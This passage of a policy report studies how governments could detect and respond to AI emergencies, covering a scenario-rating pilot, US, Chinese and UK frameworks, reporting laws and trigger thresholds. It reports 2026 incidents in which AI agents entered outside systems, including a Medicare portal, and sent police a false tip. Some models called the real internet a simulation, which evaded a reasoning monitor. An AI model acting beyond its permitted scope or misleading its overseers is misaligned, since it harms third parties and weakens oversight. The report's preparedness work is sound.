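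Mengesha and four colleagues in the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, a volunteer-style research programme, tried the method on AI in the summer of 2026. They looked at four classes of threat: loss of control, AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, and power concentration, in which AI helps a few people gain control over everyone else.

To avoid choosing only the scenarios that came to mind, they described each class by three yes-or-no questions, which they call axes, and looked for a scenario to fit every combination of answers. For biological threats, the questions were whether someone intended the outcome, whether the user was authorised to use the AI for that purpose, and whether access to the AI was concentrated or widespread. One combination would describe terrorists using a freely available model, and another would describe an accident at an authorised laboratory.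 For loss of control, the questions were whether access was concentrated, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI systems had begun to improve themselves. When several scenarios fitted a combination, the team chose the more severe one.

Three yes-or-no axes give eight combinations per class, or 32 across the four classes. The paper gives the number of scenarios as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so a few combinations apparently had no scenario. The method makes the choice of axes visible, but it does not remove bias, because another team would choose other axes.

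#### How the ratings work

A capability in the pilot is a function paired with a target, such as containing a model's deployment or containing its supply of computing power. The team listed 65 of them. Raters put each capability through three yes-or-no tests, which the team calls gates, and then scored it on two three-point scales:

- *Applicable*: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
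- *Deployable*: could a competent government use it in time without preparing specially?
- *Necessary*: would the response fail without it because nothing could replace it?
- *Effectiveness*: from making no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis.
- *Externalities*: from costing only money and effort to causing harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the original risk.

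A capability can score well on one scale and badly on the other. Shutting down a large cloud provider might stop an escaped model but also cut off hospitals that use the same provider. Separate scores show both effects, which an average would hide.

Raters also had to decide when in the scenario the government would use the capability. They chose the earliest moment when there was a need, the capability could reach its target, and a good-faith government that already had it would know it should act and agree to do so. The last condition leaves out most of the delays that warning research describes. In the flood survey, county emergency managers were much less willing to activate a plan when neighbouring counties had decided against it. If officials held back in a similar way over an AI report, they would use the capability later than a hopeful rater assumed, and an early shutdown would be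 less effective than its rating suggested.

The team then turned the ratings into priorities by applying five decision rules, each representing a strategy that a government might adopt.

| Decision rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it |
| --- | --- |
| No-regret | meets a need and helps at least partly, with side effects that are not severe |
| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis, with side effects that are not severe |
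| Do-no-harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no realistic substitute |
| Worst-case | meets the load-bearing rule in a scenario that threatens human existence |

A capability's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it counts, so one that counted in 14 of 28 scenarios would score 0.5. The method deliberately does not weight scenarios by likelihood, but a threat that appears in more scenarios still has more influence on the result.

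#### What the pilot found

Two capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, scored highest under nearly every rule. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could therefore start building them before agreeing on how likely an AI emergency is or how much risk to accept. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which the score for mobilising institutions fell to 0.04 (about one scenario in 28) and containing a deployed model rose to the highest score, 0.32 (about nine in 28).

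Agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it appears. All five require a capability to help at least partly, so one that is mildly useful in most scenarios will rank well under several of them. The order changed when the rule required a decisive effect. A government that funded only the capabilities at the top of the other columns might coordinate its response well but still have no means of stopping the AI system.

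The pilot also suggested that governments would find it harder to improvise in loss-of-control and power-concentration emergencies than in biological or cyber ones. The gap between the capabilities that the scenarios called for and those that a competent government could field without preparation was 62% for loss of control, 57% for power concentration, 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks. This difference is plausible, because health and cybersecurity agencies already exist. In some loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities that the team rated were indispensable at once, and the team infers that a government with only some of them may in effect have none. That inference depends on raters' judgements about which capabilities could substitute for others in emergencies that no government has yet handled.

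All these figures are provisional. The team ran out of person-hours after rating 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and does not claim that the ratings are representative. A full matrix with several raters would need thousands of judgements. The team tried language models as extra raters but says that researchers must first check them against experts. The ratings also show only what a government would need, so each country would have to audit what it has. They do not show when a government should act or invest. The pilot is best read as showing that a small group can apply the method to AI, with a few results worth testing on a larger panel.

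### What governments have in place for AI

The United States has the most detailed guidance on AI agents that act outside their instructions. On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) jointly published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. According to the National Law Review, the agencies mainly had in mind agents that work on long tasks with little human supervision, and companies that deploy agents can also apply the practices.

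The agencies' definition of a control incident is the most useful part for emergency planning, because it covers agents that get round human oversight as well as those that go beyond their task. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. (The documents use "SI", for "super intelligence", because a recent executive order directed agencies to use that term for AI.) In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its data is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem. A control incident may not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include moving money without permission and operating physical equipment in unauthorised ways.

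If an attacker hides commands in a document that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection, the agencies do not treat the agent's resulting actions as "uninstructed". They therefore do not count the event as a control incident. Responders would need to know why the agent acted before they could classify the event, and they may not be able to find out in the first hours.

Under the reporting practices, an organisation first tells anyone whose systems the agent compromised, including third parties that were not the final target, and shares timelines and transcripts with their response teams. It then makes any reports the law requires, and finally sends voluntary reports on the incident or near-miss to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. The agencies want the voluntary reports to cover what the agent did without permission and why, and which systems it broke into.

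The organisations most likely to be harmed get less help. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that between July and October 2026 four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 incidents in which agents acted without authorisation during training or evaluation. About half reached an outside party, including the Australian government's Medicare portal, and OpenAI told Australia 84 days after the breach. None of the outside parties was training or evaluating an agent when the incident reached it. The writer co-founded a security company and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the gap in help follows from the audience the agencies wrote for.

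In the US, NIST said in a November 2026 road map that it would update its main guide to handling computer security incidents. One part of the update would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. MeriTalk reports that the road map sets no deadlines. The second part would matter because the current guide is for cybersecurity incidents only, as Nelson (2026) told a NIST workshop in May 2026 in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. That guide would not apply if an AI system gave hospitals wrong answers without anyone attacking it.

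The United States has had a National Cyber Incident Response Plan for large cyberattacks since 2016, and CISA published a draft update in December 2024. According to Matthews's *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, the draft grades incidents on six levels, from zero (unconfirmed or insignificant incidents) to five (an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives).

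China has put AI into its general emergency system. In February 2025 its new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the areas that need mass monitoring and prevention. In September 2025 the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued guidelines for emergencies at generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and they follow the four phases that China's Emergency Response Law applies to every emergency: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

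This resembles all-hazards planning, since officials add a new hazard to a system whose phases they already know. But Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, judge that current Chinese measures mainly target harmful content and security problems, and that measures to reduce catastrophic risk during research and development remain underdeveloped. A national plan can include AI before anyone has worked out how to contain an escaped model.

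The UK has strong general emergency arrangements, but they largely don't cover AI emergencies. Its risk register treats AI as a chronic risk (a long-term pressure that makes other problems worse) rather than an acute one (an event that could call for an emergency response). Mengesha and colleagues therefore consider the National Capabilities Assessment the UK's only current way to prepare for a sudden AI crisis. They say it lacks a set of AI scenarios, which their method could supply. Treating AI as a chronic risk is reasonable for gradual harms such as job losses, but it would leave the theft of a model out of the register.

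In a July 2025 report published by the research organisation RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined incidents in which human oversight fails to constrain an AI system. They found that governments and companies had no common framework for analysing such incidents and no clear threshold at which one should trigger an emergency response. The October 2026 practices partly provide the shared definition they recommended, at least for the United States. The practices also include severity scoring, but that is for the organisation running the agent and does not settle when a government should take over.

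### The case that existing plans are enough

Most of the harm from an AI emergency would look familiar. If an AI system took down a payment network, people would be unable to buy food or fuel, and officials would need the plans they already have for a long banking outage. If someone used a model to make a pathogen, doctors would treat patients and health agencies would trace the spread of the disease in the usual way. The pilot is consistent with this, since its raters thought governments could improvise more of the response to biological and cyber emergencies.

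The law may also cover more than its drafters expected. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* notes that many US state emergency statutes define a disaster broadly enough to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property.

Existing agencies have already responded to a risk from AI agents without a special plan. In early 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security, and the national computer emergency team warned that it could misread instructions and delete emails or important production data. These were precautions against software that people had chosen to install. Regulators did not have to find it or regain control of it, so the episode provides little evidence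 about how agencies would handle a model that is actively evading shutdown.

A separate AI plan also has drawbacks. Staff have to learn it and remember it between emergencies, and officials may lose time arguing over whether an event is an AI emergency or a cyberattack. A government could also repeat the UK's mistake with influenza by preparing in detail for one AI scenario. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the US agencies built the October practices on existing cybersecurity guidance, which suggests they took a similar view.

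### The case that they are not

The first objection is that existing arrangements may be too slow. Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, and NIST concluded that response cycles built for conventional software may break down. Setting new objectives every 12 hours suits a wildfire, but an agent that can copy itself in minutes may have moved several times before the incident commander's first planning meeting. Nobody knows how often this would happen, and the incidents that companies took weeks to disclose suggest that the slowest step is often people telling one another. The need for speed is therefore a stronger reason for automatic shutdown by whoever runs the system, and for prior agreement on who else must be told, than for a faster committee.

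Responders may also not know who or what is responsible. The same intrusion could come from a foreign government using an AI tool, a criminal who has hijacked a company's agent, or an agent acting without instructions. Depending on which it was, the police, the intelligence services or an AI regulator might have a claim to lead. AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce the event. Unified command partly solves this problem because it lets agencies work together before they settle the cause, provided that their plans do not require a known cause before anyone can take charge.

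Private companies own most of what responders would need. Workshop participants cited by ExecutiveGov said that model developers, cloud providers and other vendors may control the technical records and the means of fixing the problem. Isolating one computer may also not be enough, since an agent can reach many connected services. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies, which lack national security expertise. Governments have faced this problem before with chemical plants and power grids. At Taft, for example, company officials knew the hazard, but local officials held the authority. With AI, however, the company that made the model, the one that sold the service and the one that owns the machines may all be separate, and some may be in other countries.

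Finally, it may be unclear which agency is in charge. Wasil and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US National Preparedness Report did not include AI-related risk, and they called for a clearer division of responsibilities and a dedicated emergency unit. In November 2025, CNAS was still asking the government to name a lead agency for AI risks. All-hazards planning does not solve this problem by itself, because it depends on someone having already decided who takes charge of each kind of event.

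The two cases are mostly about different parts of the response. Existing plans are adequate, or nearly so, for handling the consequences of an AI emergency, such as patients without care or towns without power. They are much weaker at handling the cause, because someone has to find an AI system and stop it. That weakness would matter most if the system stayed active after the first harm.

### What to keep, adapt and build

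A government does not need AI-specific versions of public warning, emergency medical care, backup procedures for hospitals or the basic structure of incident command. Writing new ones would spend money on duplicates and confuse the people who have to use them.

Existing severity scales need adapting for AI emergencies. On the US cyber scale, a company's unconfirmed report that its model had copied itself elsewhere could start at level zero, the same level as a trivial incident, because nobody had verified the report and no damage had occurred yet. Planners could add a rule giving unconfirmed reports about highly capable models a higher provisional level until someone has checked them. This would bring in senior officials sooner but cause some false alarms.

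Unified command would also have to include engineers from AI companies and cloud providers, in person or remotely, with authority from their employers to act. Participants in the NIST workshop recommended writing incident notification, audit rights and the preservation of evidence into contracts with vendors. A government can do this for the AI services it buys, but it has less leverage over a company that supplies only private customers. CISA has also run exercises with companies and used them to draft a collaboration playbook, which would be a sensible place to record company contacts.

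The missing capabilities are harder to borrow from plans for other emergencies. The pilot's worst-case scenarios, unlike the less severe ones, required the ability to contain an AI system's computing power, models, deployment and infrastructure. Few existing plans give an agency a rehearsed way to contain any of these. There is also little guidance for an organisation that finds somebody else's AI agent inside its systems and needs to know whom to call, what evidence to keep and whether it can demand a shutdown.

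The easiest gap to close is the lack of a designated leader. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each class of AI crisis in advance, down to the office where possible, and checking which companies and foreign regulators would take part in a response. They cite research by Chatham House, a London policy institute, which found that governments built such networks only during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19. In the UK, the Cabinet Office led the 2026 capabilities assessment, but no body is responsible for working out which AI capabilities the government needs across its departments.

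## Detecting a hazard that people cannot see or feel

A lead agency can only respond to an emergency it knows about. People can see a flood or a fire and ring the emergency services, but an AI emergency may begin on a company's computers, where nobody outside can see it and the company's own staff may not notice.

### What cues do

People who see smoke or rising water, or feel the ground shake, know that something is wrong before any official tells them. These cues also make a warning easier to check, because a resident who hears that the river is about to flood can look out of the window. Other people's behaviour is a cue too. The review of hurricane studies by Huang, Lindell and Prater found that storm conditions and seeing others leave both consistently influenced whether households evacuated.

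Cues that people can see or feel do not make them act at once. Evacuation started slowly after Japan's 2011 earthquake, but nobody had to persuade the evacuees that the earthquake had happened.

Officials rely on cues as well. A minister who sees a flooded high street on television can recognise the emergency without a hydrologist's explanation, and the county emergency managers in the flood survey were strongly influenced by neighbouring counties. In an AI emergency, a government may have neither kind of cue, because there may be nothing to film and other governments may be waiting for the same information.

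### Why an AI emergency may not look like one

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent was researching medical spending for an internal task and lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. It got in through the portal's public interface without a password and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that government systems did not detect the breach and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why.

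A month later, one of Anthropic's Claude models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Because the police website flagged the tip as spam, it never reached homicide investigators, and the police had no reason to ask what had written it.

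Other incidents may look like human attacks or ordinary faults. When a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, it remained unconfirmed whether the attackers had used AI. A hospital whose software starts giving wrong answers would probably call the supplier's help desk, as it would for any other fault.

Specialists can also misread what they find. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It called these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had described the real internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) concluded that this reasoning was biased and that the models had considerable evidence the systems were real. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed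 from the model's own statements. A minister briefed in July would have heard a milder account than one briefed after the later assessment.

### How instruments replace the senses

Natural gas has no smell, so suppliers add a strong-smelling compound that lets people with no training notice a leak. Nobody can do this for radiation, so people have to rely on meters, on staff who know what a normal reading is, and on an institution that will report an abnormal one.

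The Chernobyl accident shows the value of having instruments owned by people who have no reason to hide an accident. On 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion, workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected abnormally high radiation. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident only after Swedish pressure.

Instrument readings alone do not determine how people respond to a hazard. Very little radiation escaped during the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, yet about 140,000 people left the area amid conflicting official statements. Residents could not see or smell radiation, so they depended on officials to explain the danger. A government facing an invisible AI hazard could overreact for the same reason.

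Responders to toxic releases often depend on records. At Mississauga, they relied on the train's manifest. Logs serve a similar purpose after an AI incident by showing which systems an agent reached and what commands it ran, but the developer usually holds the most complete logs.

AI has no equivalent of a radiation meter, because loss of control has no agreed unit of measurement and no background level to compare readings with. It might be possible to add a marker that makes AI agents easier to detect, as gas companies add a smell to gas. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, supports tools including cryptographic identification of agents, which could let website owners recognise an agent's visit and trace it to a company. This would help with agents whose developers had fitted the identifier, but it would do little against a stolen model whose new owner had removed it.

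### The stand-ins for AI

Capability evaluations test what a model can do, usually before its release. Like a flood map, they can show that a hazard is possible but not that an emergency has started. They can also miss a hazard. Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misconduct as severe as that in the cybersecurity tests. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope.

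The company has since built such tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the most serious incident, was willing to commit a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the tests are themselves simulations. Testing can also create the hazard. All four incidents Anthropic assessed happened during evaluations that a partner had built, in which a configuration error left the models connected to the internet.

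Monitoring by developers is the closest thing to a smoke detector. Companies keep transcripts, or records of what a model wrote and did, and can search them for signs of trouble. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set in which the model also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

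Monitoring a model while it runs could give much earlier notice. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the known incidents and found that those designed to block harmful actions caught them reliably. A separate monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning described the environment as simulated. Anthropic ran these tests itself on incidents it already knew about, so they give little indication of how many unfamiliar incidents the monitors would catch.

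Outside review can reveal what a developer has missed. Anthropic found the fourth incident while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR is now investigating all four incidents under an initial eight-week agreement, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. Because METR came in after the incidents and with Anthropic's consent, its role is closer to that of an accident investigator than a monitoring station.

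The organisations whose systems agents reach have records too. TechRadar advises them to keep their own logs where an agent cannot alter them, and to check the agent's account of its actions. It also warns that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. Services Australia heard about the June breach about a week before logs kept for that long would have expired.

Incident and near-miss reports bring some of this evidence to governments. The voluntary reports that US agencies requested in October 2026 would help officials see patterns across companies. But somebody has to recognise an incident before reporting it, and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, says that worrying behaviour in AI products already in use often gets dismissed as "glitches". IST's researchers have proposed five severity levels that follow such behaviour from laboratory tests to products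 and then to widespread failure (*Q&A*, 2026). These levels might help officials without technical training ask better questions about a report. The researchers based them on patterns they saw in past incidents, which does not yet show that officials would interpret a new incident correctly.

### How long discovery and notice took in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show how slowly these stand-ins can work. A TechRadar article by a security company's co-founder lists three of the delays, and accounts from those involved confirm two of them, with a small correction. The table shows the number of days since the event in brackets.

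| Incident | Event | Developer finds it | Those affected hear | Source of the dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August (at most 54 days) | 10 September (83 days) | Documents tabled in Australia's parliament |
| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September (72 days) | 7 October (81 days) | Philadelphia police |
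| Gemini, Google's model, breaches three companies | May | Not stated | Google confirms it after roughly four months | TechRadar |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | April onwards | From 23 July (about three months for the earliest) | Public report on 30 July | Anthropic |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January | August (about seven months) | After discovery, date not stated | Anthropic |

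The usual figure for the delay between the Australian breach and the notice is 84 days. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that Albanese dated the breach to 18 June and the notice to 10 September. It was already 19 June in Australia when the agent got in, so the figure seems to combine an American date with an Australian one.

CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* gives the police's dates, which confirm the 72 days. *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), from the Japanese trade publication ITmedia, reports that Anthropic notified the police on 8 October, a day after the date the police give. The Google figure comes only from TechRadar and is the least certain in the table.

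In both cases with full dates, most of the delay came before the company knew about the incident. Discovery took up to 54 of the 83 days in Australia and 72 of the 81 in Philadelphia. Immediate notification would have saved nine days in Philadelphia and at least 29 in Australia, where OpenAI may have logged the breach somewhat before 12 August. Any further reduction would have required finding the incidents sooner. The table also has a selection bias because it can include only incidents that somebody eventually found.

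The companies' delays after discovery resemble milling. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give the Australian agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. ITmedia reports that Anthropic notified the police after completing technical checks.

#### What happened after the email arrived

OpenAI's warning then moved slowly through the Australian government. According to Information Age, the company emailed a Services Australia inbox for security tip-offs from the public at 2.42am on 10 September. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the message the following afternoon, a Friday. They began validating the report on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. That day they also rated the incident "low" in impact, informed the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and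 took the portal offline.

The prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on Saturday 19 September, nine days after the email. That afternoon a member of the minister's staff asked whether Services Australia had involved the institute. The agency's security chief replied that it had not, because the first task had been to deal with the breach "from a cyber incident perspective".

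Services Australia handled the leaking website sensibly, finding the flaw and closing the portal within three working days of reading the email. But the "low" rating measured the damage to the agency's data, not what the breach implied about OpenAI's control of its agents. OpenAI had taken nearly two months to notice that its agent had broken into a government system, and the body best placed to judge what that meant was among the last to hear about it.

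### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law on reporting AI incidents.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or theft of its weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

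From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred.

Under the EU's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the European AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, without undue delay. An accompanying voluntary code of practice gives signatories two days to make a first report of serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

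All these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident or of its model's involvement, so they would not have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic found the false tip. They could have shortened the delay in Australia, where OpenAI took at least 29 days to give notice, but the Medicare breach probably falls outside California's definition because nobody was hurt. A report to California would have gone to the state's emergency office, so the duty to tell Services Australia would have had to come from somewhere else, such as Australian law or the voluntary US practices.

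The Future Society criticizes these laws on the grounds that "reporting is not response", since no US federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The reports would still help if the government had someone ready to read them.

### Would a visible disaster supply the missing cue?

People who work on AI policy often talk about a "warning shot", an event serious enough to reveal a larger danger but small enough to leave time for a response. Some expect such an event to make an abstract risk obvious to everyone at once, in a way that evaluations and reports cannot.

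Governments have responded to hazards that people cannot see or feel before. Within five months of Chernobyl, they negotiated two binding conventions, one on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and one on providing assistance. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Even the minor Medicare breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the Australian government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

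Others argue that an event serves as a warning only to people who already have a way to interpret it. When the Chernobyl accident happened in 1986, the International Atomic Energy Agency had technical staff whom both Cold War blocs trusted, and the Soviet Union was a member. Before the ozone hole was discovered, scientists had spent a decade on the theory that certain chemicals destroyed ozone, the United Nations had set up a framework for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had developed alternatives.

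Shocks have led to much less when that preparation, or the political will to use it, was missing. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding international action plan. After Covid-19, the World Health Organization's members took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which has no direct enforcement authority and does not include the United States.

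These are a few famous cases, and they concern treaties, which are harder to achieve than domestic reforms. Three Mile Island led to no treaty, but it did lead to major reforms of US nuclear regulation and a new industry body that inspected plants. Chernobyl later prompted an international version of that body. A modest AI incident might similarly persuade one government to fix its own procedures, even if it did not change international policy.

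The political scientist Thomas Birkland's work on focusing events helps explain why AI incidents may not easily do even this. He defines a focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that policymakers and the public learn about at almost the same time. The last condition matters because nobody has long to decide how to describe the event before others learn about it.

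The Medicare breach did not meet that condition. OpenAI knew about it by mid-August, but Services Australia found out on 11 September and the public on 24 September. Before the public knew, according to Information Age, the Services Australia security chief told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Wanting to fix a flaw before announcing it is reasonable, but the delay also gave the company and the government time to prepare their accounts of the breach.

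People may also blame an AI disaster on the wrong cause. Scientists still disagree about where Covid-19 came from, and showing that someone had used AI to design a pathogen would be even harder. Even if people correctly identify AI's role, they might not become more cautious. A government that suffers an AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, may respond by buying more AI for its own defence. Governments that wait for a warning shot are also assuming that people will be able to recover from the first serious event.

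Governments have sometimes acted on a danger they had never seen. The United States began its atomic bomb programme based on physicists' calculations, years before anyone had witnessed a nuclear explosion. But officials were willing to believe the experts, who wanted them to build something. It may be harder to persuade a government to restrict a profitable technology on the same kind of evidence.

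The evidence from 2026 favours the view that interpretation has to come first. The Philadelphia tip alarmed nobody while it sat in a spam folder, and became a public incident only when Anthropic explained what it was. A government can prepare cheaply by sending every report of an AI system acting without authorisation, however minor the damage, to people who can judge what it reveals about the system. Australia's AI Safety Institute would then have heard about the Medicare breach on 11 September, when Services Australia first read the email, instead of eight days later.

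## Setting the triggers for action

Once a report about an AI system reaches someone who can judge it, the government has to decide what to do. Officials can make much of that decision beforehand, when nobody is under pressure, by writing down which signal starts which action and who may start it. Choosing how strong the signal must be is difficult because the government will disrupt services for nothing if the threshold is too low, and will act after most of the harm has happened if it is too high.

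### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasting offers a simple rule for choosing a threshold. A fruit grower who hears that frost is possible can pay to protect the trees, or do nothing and risk the crop. The protection costs the same whether or not the frost comes, but it saves the crop only if it does. Call the cost of acting C, the loss that acting would avert L, and the probability of harm p. Acting costs C for certain and saves p × L on average, so it is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C. Dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

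p > C / L

If protecting the trees costs £1,000 and would save fruit worth £20,000, the grower should act on any chance of frost above 5%.

L may be much less than the total harm. Suppose a stolen AI model could do £1 billion of damage, and shutting down the computers it runs on would cost £20 million. If the shutdown would prevent all the damage, it is worth ordering once the chance of that damage reaches 2%. If the thieves have copied the model elsewhere and the shutdown would prevent only a tenth of the damage, the threshold rises to 20%. A government that waits for better evidence may therefore face a higher threshold, because the thieves have had time to copy the model.

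The answer also depends on whose costs and losses count. Suppose taking a service offline would cost its owner £10 million, and a serious incident would cost the owner £20 million and everyone else £980 million. An owner who counted only its own losses would wait until the chance of an incident passed 50%, while a government that counted everyone's losses would act at 1%. This is a reason for governments to set their own triggers, even where companies have sensible ones.

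The rule works best for decisions that are made often, because it relies on gains and losses averaging out. A grower can survive one bad year, but a government facing harm it could not recover from has reason to act at a lower probability than the rule gives.

### What one alarm means

To use the rule, officials need the probability that the danger is real. This can be surprisingly low even after a reliable indicator raises an alarm. Suppose 1% of the reports a government receives about AI agents concern a real danger. An indicator, such as an automated check of the developer's logs, catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

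Out of 10,000 reports, 100 are real, and the indicator flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, so an alarm means about a 15% chance of real danger. Harmless reports are so common that even a 5% error rate on them produces most of the alarms.

A 15% chance justifies a step that costs 2% of the loss it would avert, such as isolating one group of servers for a day, but not one that costs 30%, such as shutting down a cloud provider that hospitals use. The indicator is still valuable because without it the chance was 1%, too low to justify even the cheaper step.

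If a second indicator of the same quality also raised an alarm, the chance would rise to about 77%, which would justify the expensive step too. This calculation assumes that the two indicators' errors are independent. They often aren't when both indicators use the same logs, because one misleading entry can cause errors in both.

The 1% base rate is the least certain number in the example, because nobody knows how often reports about AI agents are serious. If only one report in 1,000 were serious, the same alarm would mean about a 1.8% chance of a serious event, just below the threshold for the cheap step. Officials should therefore try several base rates before settling on a trigger. They should also define the trigger as something people can observe, such as two separate alarms within a day, because the county emergency managers in the flood survey answered differently when the same probability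 came in a different format.

Governments should therefore set different thresholds for different responses, taking minor, reversible steps on weak evidence and waiting for stronger evidence before taking disruptive ones. The early steps can also supply that stronger evidence, for example if the first alarm requires a developer to preserve its logs and make an engineer available by telephone. Grading incidents by severity, as China does on four levels, is useful only if each grade triggers a particular action.

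### How triggers have worked for other hazards

#### Nuclear plants

US nuclear plants use emergency action levels, which are conditions staff can check in the control room, such as a radiation reading above a set value or a loss of all electrical power for longer than a set time. Each condition belongs to one of four classes, from an "unusual event" to a "general emergency", and each class triggers a list of actions. In a general emergency, the plant must give state and local authorities recommendations for protecting the public.

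The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires operators to be able to assess and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the indications becoming available, and to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring it. It does not allow them to treat the first 15 minutes as a grace period for fixing the fault to avoid a declaration. At Three Mile Island in 1979, before these rules existed, staff declared a site emergency almost three hours after the accident began.

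A written trigger can still produce a slow response if a senior official has to approve it. At Fukushima in 2011, the operator told the government that the plant had met the legal condition for a nuclear emergency, but the prime minister did not declare the emergency until more than two hours later. At US nuclear plants, the staff who read the instruments declare the emergency. But severe accidents are rare, so most of the evidence for the US system comes from drills and minor events.

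Like a nuclear plant operator, an AI developer has the instruments and is the first to know when something goes wrong. Unlike AI developers, plant operators answer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at the plants, fines operators who classify events wrongly and can order a shutdown.

#### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Two international groups that the United Nations endorsed, one for asteroid warnings and one for planning space missions, have agreed thresholds for different steps:

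| Step | Chance of impact | Time until impact | Size of the asteroid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warn governments | Above 1% | No limit | Over 10 metres |
| Start planning a space mission | Above 1% | Within 50 years | Over 50 metres |
| Start preparing on the ground | Above 10% | Within 20 years | Over 20 metres |

In late January 2025, the estimated chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in December 2032 passed 1%, and the warning network issued its first notification of this kind. The estimate peaked at 3.1% in mid-February. Within a week, more observations had reduced it almost to zero.

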